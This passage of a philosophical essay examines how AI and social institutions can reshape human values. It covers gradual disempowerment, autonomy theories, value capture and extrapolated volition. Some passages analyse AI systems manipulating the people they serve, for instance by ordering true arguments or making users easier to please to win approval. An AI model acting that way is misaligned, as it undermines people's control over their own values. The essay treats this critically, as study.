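The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. People secure this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers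 and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideologies also need living followers, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out.

If AI systems can do the work, this second kind of influence weakens, which in turn weakens some of the first kind. A strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers. Competition pushes firms and states to switch to AI, since those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues offer oil states as a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

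Kulveit and colleagues concede in a note that culture is the awkward case, because it produces much of what people want. This is the problem of endogenous preferences again. They reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects human welfare, but answering that requires a standard of welfare that consists of more than people's current wants.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop AI from replacing them even if they notice it happening, because companies that profit from the replacement can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions. They also don't expect one social system to keep the others in check. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves the economic problem, but citizens then depend on the state for their living and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

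Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and resist, sometimes simply because they dislike being pushed. The expectation of powerful AI could set off social conflict well before the technology arrives, and so change the course of events. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail. He thinks history makes it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

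This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss unions, regulation and protest, but mostly as forces that AI will weaken. Jedlička, though, gives reasons to expect resistance, not to expect it to succeed, and resistance has usually had power because someone needed the people resisting. Much therefore depends on timing, since people who organise while employers and governments still need them have leverage that their children may lack.

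Historical evidence also supports the more hopeful objection that values formed under one set of institutions can sustain others for a long time, even when the original reason for those values has weakened. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. If Putnam is right, Italy's civic habits survived for centuries after the free cities disappeared. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody. The further claim that disempowerment could end in human extinction is much more speculative. It requires AI to outcompete people for land and energy as well as jobs, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks.

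### Aligning AI and institutions together

If the argument is even partly right, an AI system that does exactly what its operator wants could still leave people worse off, because the operator's own incentives are the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output and of major business decisions that AI accounts for. They also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since any country that ignores them gains an advantage. In the longer run, they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and agency intact in systems made up of many people and machines, though they admit that nobody has a concrete plan.

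*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, argues that developers and policymakers should align AI systems and institutions at the same time, because values get lost from one level to the next. For example, a person may want meaningful connection with friends, but the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Similarly, pressure over test scores in schools leaves parents and voters with no easy way to ask for an education that helps children become creative or well-rounded.

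The proposed remedy is a "thick" model of value, which would record why someone cares about a thing and how it connects to their other commitments. Systems could then tell a lasting value from a craving or a fad. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The proposal also covers negotiation, markets and regulation, but its proponents say it is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Another difficulty, suggested by the theory of joint equilibrium, is that an institution that acts on a formal description of people's values will reward the values that fit the description, and parents may come to teach those.

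Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the aim of representing whatever people value, because some widespread values sustain bad institutions. In a country where officials expect bribes, an assistant that adapted to local norms would help users manage the payments and make the corruption more efficient. They want developers to train every system to be competent while meeting fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to leave room for different values beyond those standards. In the role-model illustration, a system that mirrors its society leaves q unchanged, however bad the equilibrium, so Kazeev and Phan want r to be close to 1 for honesty in every society.

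Their proposal is easier to put into practice than a thick model of value, because developers can test accuracy and honesty against something other than users' approval. Lawfulness is harder, since laws can be unjust and some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan say that developers facing such a requirement must either obey or leave the market. The Kuba study gives a reason for caution even where the laws are good. If software reliably refused to help anyone cheat, parents might see less need to teach their children not to cheat, though the children would still have many dealings that don't involve software.

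## When a change of values is legitimate

The argument's fourth premise, that consent gained by changing people lacks authority, holds only if some ways of changing people are wrong. What makes them wrong must be something specific about the process, not just that something outside the person caused the change. A man may owe his love of independence to his job, and a woman may owe her trust in strangers to the town where her grandparents grew up. If outside causes made a value illegitimate, nobody would have any legitimate values, including the critic who objects to AI's influence.

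Nora Ammann calls a change of values legitimate when the way it came about meets certain criteria, whatever the person ends up valuing. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes how a government makes decisions rather than the merits of each one. She judges the process because a change of values also changes the standards the person would use to judge the result.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

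Ammann's first character, Daniel, dozes through parts of a jazz concert he attends with a friend who loves the music. He suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening closely to jazz and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually loves jazz as deeply as his friend does.

Elsa also has no feeling for jazz until she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering substances to make all its members love jazz, and these work on Elsa. Finley starts with no attitude to jazz. A video platform's recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

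All three end up with the same harmless enthusiasm, so any difference in how we judge them must come from how they acquired it. Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change acceptable and Elsa's objectionable. She attributes the difference to how far each person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then exploited her psychology and took that control away.

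Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley wasn't looking for jazz, and the company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden people's tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back and decide whether to keep watching. But this is very different from what the cult did to Elsa. Finley's case is the closest to the invented housing consultation, where many residents had no settled view of the plan and formed one partly from material that a system had selected for approval.

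Ammann's condition that people be able to correct course is open to question, because some worthwhile changes, such as having a child, can't be stopped halfway. A reader of her essay compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop. Ammann accepts that her standard will exclude some changes people would have been glad of. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, but she thinks abandoning the standard would risk something much worse. For a change like parenthood, it seems more reasonable to require that people know beforehand that they can't turn back.

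### What makes a value one's own

Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point. Philosophers have long debated a closely related question in their work on autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, from authenticity, which requires a person's motives to be in some sense her own. Daniel, Elsa and Finley may all be competent adults, so the dispute about them mainly concerns authenticity.

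Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, and it is a "volition" if the person wants a particular desire to move her to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt later required people to identify with their desires wholeheartedly.

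Daniel meets this standard easily, and so does Finley, if Finley is glad of the obsession. But Elsa may meet it too. If the cult was thorough, she loves jazz, wants that love to guide her and has no reservations. Cyr describes this as a popular objection to accounts based only on the structure of a person's mind at the time of action, since a manipulator can produce the required structure. The standard also leads to a regress if oppression or self-deception can shape a second-order desire, because that desire then needs endorsement from a third-order desire, and so on.

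Frankfurt apparently accepted the result. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, reads him as denying that we need to distinguish a manipulated person from an unmanipulated one with an identical mind. This view has some merit, because it is presumptuous to tell Elsa that her love of jazz isn't really hers. But it would also make the fourth premise useless, because the better a system became at changing people, the more completely they would endorse the changes.

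John Christman responded by adding personal history to the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, namely the process by which someone acquires beliefs and desires (Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). Under his original conditions, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

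Elsa now fails the test, however contented she is, because the cult's drugs and techniques inhibited her reflection. Daniel passes because he paid attention to the change throughout. To judge Finley's case, we have to guess whether they would have resisted had they known that the company was trying to keep them watching. Many people know roughly this about their own feeds and keep scrolling. Someone can also dislike the method but value the result. Christman noticed this difficulty himself and gave the example of a person who loves playing the piano but hates how she learned.

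Christman's revised condition fits that example better. It requires that a person would not feel alienated from a value if she reflected on it at length in light of how she acquired it. Weimer objects that Elsa would be reflecting with a mind the cult has shaped, so the problem with Frankfurt's account returns. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that making reflection central appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Finley faces a further difficulty, because part of the relevant history is in a company's software and introspection can't reveal it.

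Alfred Mele designed a pair of cases to show why it matters how a person came to have her values. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to work in the ordinary way. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about other things. Their dean then has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. The two women now have the same values and endorse them equally. If Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth does not, only their histories can explain the difference.

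As Weimer sets out Mele's account, a value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. (Mele makes exceptions, for instance where she arranged the bypassing herself.) Those capacities include assessing her values rationally and revising them. Daniel used them to change himself, but the cult bypassed Elsa's, so her love of jazz is not authentically hers if she can't now get rid of it. If a month away from the cult would cure her, we would have to object to what it did on other grounds, such as that drugging people is wrong even when the effects wear off. Finley's case depends on how much of the viewing came from considered enjoyment and how much from compulsion, which researchers could at least investigate.

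Whether a change of values is legitimate depends on more than how it came about. Mele also imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to addict herself to heroin to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but finds that she can't shed the desire for the drug. Although she chose to acquire the desire, she no longer controls it. Yet being unable to shed a value doesn't always make it less one's own. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and few people would conclude that his convictions weren't his own.

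Weimer's explanation is that people keep control of a value when they can recognise that new evidence calls for a review, carry out the review rationally and act on its conclusion. If someone had shown Luther good evidence that a translator had invented the biblical passages Luther relied on, and he had been unable to take it in, we would start to doubt his control over his commitments. The same idea improves on Ammann's requirement that people be able to correct course. Daniel probably can't make himself stop loving jazz, but that is no defect in his autonomy so long as he could reconsider his habits if going to concerts were ruining his marriage.

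Other philosophers think these accounts focus too much on the individual mind. They call autonomy relational because people develop and exercise it through relationships and under social conditions such as class and gender. Baumann (2008) points out that even Frankfurt's and Mele's accounts are compatible with this broad claim, so it no longer separates the rival accounts, which disagree about how social conditions matter. On causal versions, good relationships help people become autonomous. On constitutive versions, certain social conditions are part of what being autonomous means, so a person who lives under someone else's command may lack autonomy even if she freely chose that life.

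Daniel's friend then contributes to his autonomy, while Elsa lacks autonomy for as long as the cult rules her life, whatever she thinks of it. For Finley, the relationship with the platform matters, including whether Finley can find out why a video appeared, change the settings or leave without losing touch with friends. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the stronger versions are no longer neutral between ways of life. Under them, a nun would not count as autonomous even if she had thought hard about her vow of obedience. Andrea Westlund has proposed a milder condition, that people be ready to answer for their commitments when others question them. The nun can meet this condition, unlike a cult member who has learned only to repeat formulas.

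The most useful of these standards for judging AI combines Mele's idea of bypassing with Weimer's idea of a continuing ability to revise one's values. By this standard, Elsa's change is illegitimate even if she doesn't complain about it. The standard depends on how a system influences people and what they can do afterwards, not on their present approval, which the system may have produced. The relational accounts add that power matters in practice, because Finley's ability to revise depends partly on what the platform allows.

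### Wanting only what is available

A change of values can be troubling even without manipulation. In the fable behind Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. In the invented town, a young tenant who can't afford a flat may come to feel he never much wanted to stay. A survey would then show one fewer person in need of housing, although nobody had built any.

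Elster objects to the adjustment because it happens without the person's awareness, unlike a deliberate decision to live contentedly within one's limits. He suggested that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the wish to do it. So one could test the tenant's preference by offering him an affordable flat. If he still prefers to leave, the preference looks like his own.

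Martha Nussbaum thinks preferences should be judged by their content as well as by how they formed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and who accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum assesses such preferences against a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that people in Jayamma's position lack autonomy. A woman who eats last to keep the peace with her husband may know what she is giving up and be making the best of bad options. Khader criticizes only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change under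 better conditions and after scrutiny.

Both philosophers judge a change of values partly by its results, so both need a defensible standard of flourishing. Ammann tries to do without one, and so gives up a way to object to cases like those in their examples, where someone reasons well and answers to nobody but still adapts her wants to an unjust lack of choice.

### How someone can direct a change they don't yet understand

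Even Daniel's case is puzzling. If he took up jazz because of something he already valued, such as his friend's company, he seems to have found only a new way to pursue what he already valued. If nothing he valued led him to jazz, his choice looks arbitrary, and it is hard to see how he directed the change. L. A. Paul, who studies experiences that transform people, doubts that such choices can be rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory, because people can't know beforehand what their new lives will be like.

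In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can act on a partial grasp of a value in order to grasp it better. She calls their reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully see. For example, Daniel can't explain what is good about jazz, but he believes his friend hears something he doesn't, so he goes to another concert and hears a little more. He treats his present understanding as inadequate and expects to outgrow it, so he is directing the change even though he can't describe where it will end.

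Finley had no such inkling at the start, which is one reason the case is mixed, but they could acquire one later. Once Finley suspects that there is more to jazz than the feed offers and starts hunting for old recordings, the rest of the change resembles Daniel's. An accidental beginning need not make the whole process illegitimate. Aspiration can hardly be the only legitimate route, though, since people often come to value things without having planned to become someone who does. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, recalls a friend who talked him into jazz and showed him the thrill of live improvisation. He then developed his own taste, and he thinks the friend would have been disappointed if it had still matched hers exactly ten years later.

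### The problem of upbringing

Children are the hardest case for Ammann's criterion. A four-year-old doesn't choose to learn honesty and can't call off the lessons. Her parents use praise, repetition and sometimes shame, none of which relies much on rational argument. By the standard of self-determination, her upbringing looks more like Elsa's change than Daniel's. Yet most people think parents ought to teach children to be honest and kind. The German mentoring trial made primary-school children more generous, though they hadn't set out to become so, and it is hard to say what anyone did wrong. Ammann recognizes the difficulty and wants to test her account on parenting and education.

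The brainwashers overrode Beth's judgement about her own life, whereas a father who stops his toddler from biting has very little judgement to override. Philosophers commonly hold that young children lack autonomy and that adults may therefore decide things for them. But if shaping someone's values is manipulation only when it bypasses capacities they already have, then a cult that raised children from birth to revere jazz wouldn't be manipulating them either.

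An upbringing can be judged partly by what it leaves the child able to do later. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off choices the child should make as an adult. Nguyen similarly distinguishes between values people receive as a seed and values they adopt ready-made. A woman may get her first values from her family or religion and then adapt them to her own life. The cult's children have a complaint if it left them unable to do this. The Chinese textbook reform is also harder to defend than the mentoring, because officials wanted students to reach particular views about their own government. The difference may be one of degree, since every curriculum favours some views and the students could still change their minds.

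But no upbringing leaves every future open. Parents who teach a child to question everything make some kinds of simple faith harder for her, just as devout parents make some kinds of doubt harder. And she later reviews her upbringing with a mind that it helped to form, which was Weimer's objection to Christman's revised condition.

On the most convincing answer, parents are trustees. A child needs some values before she can assess any, so parents may shape her in ways that would be wrong with an adult. Their licence comes from this need and shrinks as she becomes able to judge for herself. This changes Ammann's criterion for early childhood, because upbringing should produce self-determination, which can't yet be the test of each lesson. The housing system has no such licence over the residents, because they were capable of forming a view on four-storey blocks, though they may not have had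 one.

### Blocking a legitimate change

An AI system can also wrong people by holding them to their old values, as the council's system would if it ignored everything residents said after the first round. An assistant that planned Daniel's evenings could do the same by never suggesting another jazz concert because he slept through one. Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate change can be a moral harm. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuing new interests would restrict their freedom, even if it respected every value they already had. She also adapts John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, arguing that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

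She worries about value collapse, an idea she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which stating values too explicitly, for instance as metrics, makes people worse at learning what matters to them. His related idea of value capture explains how people come to adopt such metrics as their own. It begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings provide an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified and often a number, and this version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. Nguyen describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough to their Fitbit step counts. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

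A person can use a number as a rough guide without being captured by it. A woman who counts her steps for three months, asks whether she feels better and then changes her target is still in charge. Capture can also happen without changing how someone states a value. An academic may go on saying that she cares about truth while judging every article she writes by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, and asking people what they value could miss it.

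His main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because schools pursued different missions. Afterwards, the rankings dominated applicants' online discussions, and most seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. This evidence for capture is inconclusive. Employers care about rankings too, so applicants have a good practical reason to follow them, and people who discuss admissions online may be unusually concerned with status. The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life is a better example in one respect, because governments became eager to rise in it even though a higher position brought no concrete reward.

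Value collapse can follow, because explicit measures narrow what people notice. Nguyen argued, in earlier work that Ammann relies on, that values guide attention and that a precise measure sets a sharp boundary on what deserves it. A student who cares about her grade average pays less attention to curiosity or wisdom, so she has fewer experiences that might show her what the average leaves out.

Large institutions can't easily avoid this by choosing better measures. In an example Nguyen borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, people in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only local people could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, so distant officials can add acres up, but the total doesn't show how many people the land will feed. An institution needs measures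 that mean the same thing everywhere, and those are bound to fit each individual badly.

The harm of value capture is hard to state because people often choose it, as when they buy step counters for motivation. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Value Capture* (2021), Nguyen claimed that people damage their own autonomy when they internalise metrics. By 2024 he was undecided, because the literature on relational autonomy had undermined an early version of the argument and because a captured person can be wholehearted, as Frankfurt required. His argument now rests on how well a value fits the person. Following Elijah Millgram, he argues that people try out a value, notice whether living by it interests or bores them, and adjust it. People who accept a measure as they find it skip that adjustment. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he made himself miserable by chasing difficulty grades, and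 began to enjoy it after he turned to elegant climbs.

This leaves a gap in Ammann's argument, since she treats the collapse of values as a threat to self-determination. Weimer's condition can fill it. Even someone who freely adopts a metric loses some control over her values if the metric keeps her from noticing reasons to revise them.

Ammann expects AI to strengthen the effect. A human recruiter who reads applications may discover that the firm wants a quality nobody had written into the criteria, while a system that optimises for the written criteria will pass over candidates with that quality more efficiently than the recruiter would. She offers this as a plausible mechanism, without measurements, and allows that technology could also help people develop their values. Capture isn't always permanent. *The Score*, from the podcast 99% Invisible, recounts how Nguyen absorbed the rankings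 of his profession until he was so bored with his own writing that he nearly quit. After ten years he could still tell from his boredom that something was wrong, and he went back to following his curiosity.

A group can similarly narrow its own values without an outsider imposing a measure. Nguyen calls this value swamping. In a lightly fictionalised example, he and his colleagues campaigned to defend the humanities at their university. They agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a more racially diverse faculty. He would have liked to include creativity, but they left it out because they had no way to track it. He accepts that some shared goals, such as vaccination, justify this loss, and wants people to set other values locally or for themselves. If the invented town chose to judge plans by approval ratings, its residents might likewise stop mentioning the old street their grandparents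 knew, even though no one had argued that it didn't matter.

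## Which standpoint can judge a change of values

Suppose a resident of the invented town objects to the first draft because the new blocks would overshadow the street where her grandparents lived. By the fifth round she has stopped caring about the street and thinks she used to be sentimental. If someone had predicted this at the start, she would have said that the system was going to talk her out of something important. The change is bad by her earlier values but good by her later ones. We can reject some changes because of how they happened, for instance if the system bypassed her reasoning, but a change produced by an acceptable process could still be for the worse. To judge whether it was, we have to apply some set of values, and the obvious candidates are the ones she had before and the ones she has now.

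Neither a person's earlier values nor their later ones are a satisfactory standard on their own. Judging only by the earlier values would mean that nobody can ever learn anything about what matters, while judging only by the later ones would count any thorough enough change as an improvement.

### Looking for something that stayed the same

Philosophers call a value instrumental if a person holds it as a means to something else, as most people value money, and terminal if she holds it for its own sake. Some people, like the critics Ammann answered, think that only instrumental values change. If they are right, the difficulty disappears, because we can judge the resident's change by her terminal values. The change would be a mistake if her new values served her terminal ones worse than her old values did.

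Some cases fit this view. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred learned the truth, he would stop wanting it to be happy, but his concern for conscious animals would not change.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes someone considering whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what others call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would then value those traits. If she valued character traits only as means to fixed ends, and these traits served her ends, knowing about them should be enough to make her want them now. She doesn't want them, so something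 other than a new fact about means probably changes her values later.

A defender of fixed terminal values can say that the recruit has wanted self-respect all along and just doesn't know how satisfying discipline feels. We can test this by supposing that, a year into her service, someone convinces her that as a disobedient civilian she could have had just as much self-respect. If obedience were only a means to self-respect, she should now be indifferent between the two characters. If she would still rather have the obedient one, as at least some recruits probably would, she has come to value obedience for its own sake. And even if the defender is right about her, we can't use self-respect to judge whether enlisting was a mistake, because either character can provide it.

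### Being glad afterwards

The recruit can predict that she will be glad she enlisted, and people often treat such predictions as reasons to act. Harman once decided to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she knew she would be glad of it the next day. But she imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and seriously harm herself, while leaving her happy with the choices and glad she took it. Nobody who knew this would take the drug because they would be glad afterward.

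The gladness is unreasonable in that case, so Harman turns to cases where it is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby now will love the child and be glad that he exists. If she waits until she is older, she will be glad that she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a child now and waiting. Harman suggests that people find the reasoning attractive because of a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to know or evaluate things, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, since a later self with better evidence is a kind of expert. But beliefs about the town's population don't change how many people live there, whereas the girl's choice creates the love that later makes her glad.

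The same trouble affects policy, where lawyers and officials sometimes ask whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They think some measure of welfare might settle the matter, despite doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. The problem also arises in *Constructive Alignment*, where one constraint on an AI system limits how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. By that measure, a resident who no longer cares about the old street would report no dissatisfaction.

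People's approval of a change in their values can be weak evidence that the change was an improvement. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of people approve when the change was an improvement, 90 per cent approve when it was not, and the rest regret it. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and then learns that a person approves, should raise the probability of improvement from 50 to about 51 per cent. Regret would be more informative, because it would lower the probability to about 33 per cent. Approval is similarly weak evidence for any process that leaves nearly everyone content, whether or not their values improved.

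### Weighing past, present and future selves

The earlier self is not a reliable judge either. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have imagined beforehand and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't yet picture the life she is judging by her present values, and she doesn't yet hold the values she would have as a mother.

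Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine, and argues that even if it were, a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what parents tell her. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist, which is the problem of later approval applied to other people's testimony.

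Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives every self a say. He had spent years unable to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he had watched friends become parents and change their minds about how to spend their time. He proposes that a person is a collective made up of past, present and future selves, rather as a university is made up of the people who have belonged to it. The present self acts as chief executive. It relies on its own beliefs about what will happen but averages the values of all the selves. When the outcome of each option a is certain, the value of choosing a is

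V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

Here U₁(a) is how good the first self finds the life that results from a, and α₁ is that self's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. A future self's values are the ones it would have if the person chose a, so they can differ from option to option. Pettigrew lets a self's weight depend on how closely it is connected to the present self through shared memories, beliefs and values, and through sacrifices that one made and the other benefits from.

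One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so the conservation job, which leaves some room for self-direction, suits her better at present. But she expects police work to make her value conformity more. Suppose conservation work would leave her values unchanged and score 8 out of 10 by them, both now and later. Police work scores 4 by her present values and 8.5 by the values she would acquire. If her present and future selves get equal weight, police work scores 6.25, which is less than 8. It scores higher than conservation work only if her future self gets more than eight ninths of the weight, and Pettigrew's account gives a future self less weight the further its values are from her present ones.

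Pettigrew also explains the flaw in judging a choice by whether the person is glad afterwards. That reasoning uses a single set of later values to compare the life she chose with the life she rejected. He thinks she should instead judge each life by the values she would have while living it. In his example, a cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, diners take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, and then eat the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then eat the chocolate. A diner will prefer chocolate whichever pill she takes, yet it seems obvious that she should choose the first menu, because she will enjoy what she eats.

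This is sensible advice for choosing a dessert, but it also favours making people easier to please. If the council's system could make residents love whatever plan it produced, their later selves would rate the result highly. Only the weights limit this effect, and the system could get round them by changing residents' values in small steps. If residents look only one round ahead each time, their next selves will always be close to their present ones and get a large weight, however much their values change in total. Pettigrew asked how someone should choose for herself when she expects her values to change, and his formula takes no account of who is causing the change or why.

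*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies both philosophers' ideas to AI assistants. It suggests that an assistant quickly update its estimate of users' values, so that it doesn't hold them to their old ones. But an assistant that does this will also follow changes in their values that it caused itself.

### Reflection under ideal conditions

Perhaps the right judge of a change in someone's values is the person they would be if they had thought the matter through. Policy-makers already use a modest version of this idea. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein judge a person's choices by that person's "purified" preferences, roughly what they would prefer if they made no errors in reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives.

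The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a far more ambitious version. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, introduces it with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. There is none in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade, because he would want that if he knew the juice was gone. Yudkowsky extends the idea to everything a person wants, asking what she would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood and controlled herself better.

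In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. He meant this to start a process, not to fix the rules permanently. Arbital's explanation of the motive uses the example of ancient Greeks instructing such a machine. They might have told it to promote glorious death in battle, and their descendants would have been stuck with that goal. Asking what the Greeks would have wanted after learning more allows for the possibility that they were wrong.

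For the resident, this means asking what she would think if she understood rents, had listened to everyone affected and knew why she used to care about the street. This test has the advantage of favouring neither her earlier nor her later view in advance, but someone has to specify how the reflection works. Arbital acknowledges that some things would change a person's mind without giving her any reason, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the brain, so the procedure must separate valid arguments from other influences that would change her mind.

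Carlsmith doubts that anyone can draw this line without relying on values that are themselves in question. He imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, while one who has read it will think it opened his eyes. If the altruist uses his present attitudes to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, he never tests those attitudes. If he leaves the decision to his ideal self, he is going in a circle, because his ideal self is the person ideal reflection would produce. Asking whether he approves of the process afterwards doesn't help, because a brainwashed person probably would too.

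The order in which someone hears arguments may also matter. Suppose, in a toy model, that the resident's view lies at 5 on a scale from 0 (protect the street) to 10 (build the flats). She takes an argument seriously only if it is within 3 points of her own view, and then she moves halfway towards it. One argument is at 8 and the other at 3. If she hears the case for building first, she moves to 6.5, and the case for the street is then too far away to affect her. If she hears the case for the street first, she moves to 4 and dismisses the case for building. More time widens the gap between these outcomes, because repeating both arguments moves her towards 8 in the first case and towards 3 in the second.

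Real people don't follow this rule exactly, but Carlsmith points out that their values also depend on chance events. Someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, and end up with values he wouldn't otherwise have had. If ideal reflection works like this, whoever arranges it can choose among its results. An AI system could do so without lying, by deciding which true things each resident hears first.

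The best reply is that reflection might still partly converge. Carlsmith allows that very few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and that any agreement among them would deserve some deference. Yudkowsky's proposal needs this kind of agreement, since the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes coincide. Ideal reflection could therefore give us fairly secure grounds for condemning extreme changes in values, but it is much less likely to settle whether someone should care about an old street. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point decide who to become, because no hypothetical self has the authority to decide for them.

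### Whether a whole society can be mistaken

In the resident's case, other people whose values hadn't changed could object to what had happened. Suppose instead that, over three generations, nearly everyone stops thinking that families owe their elderly relatives any company, and nobody regrets the change, including the elderly. Whether this change could be a mistake depends on what moral claims are about and what could make them true, which are the questions metaethics studies.

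According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If families do owe the old their company, the whole society has gone wrong, and that moral fact is the ground for saying so. In a later essay, Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism is that it gives us no suitable way to find out the moral facts, although he notes that mathematics raises a similar puzzle. Plastic values strengthen the objection. If people detect moral facts through their sense of what matters, and that sense can shift, the third generation will feel just as confident as the first.

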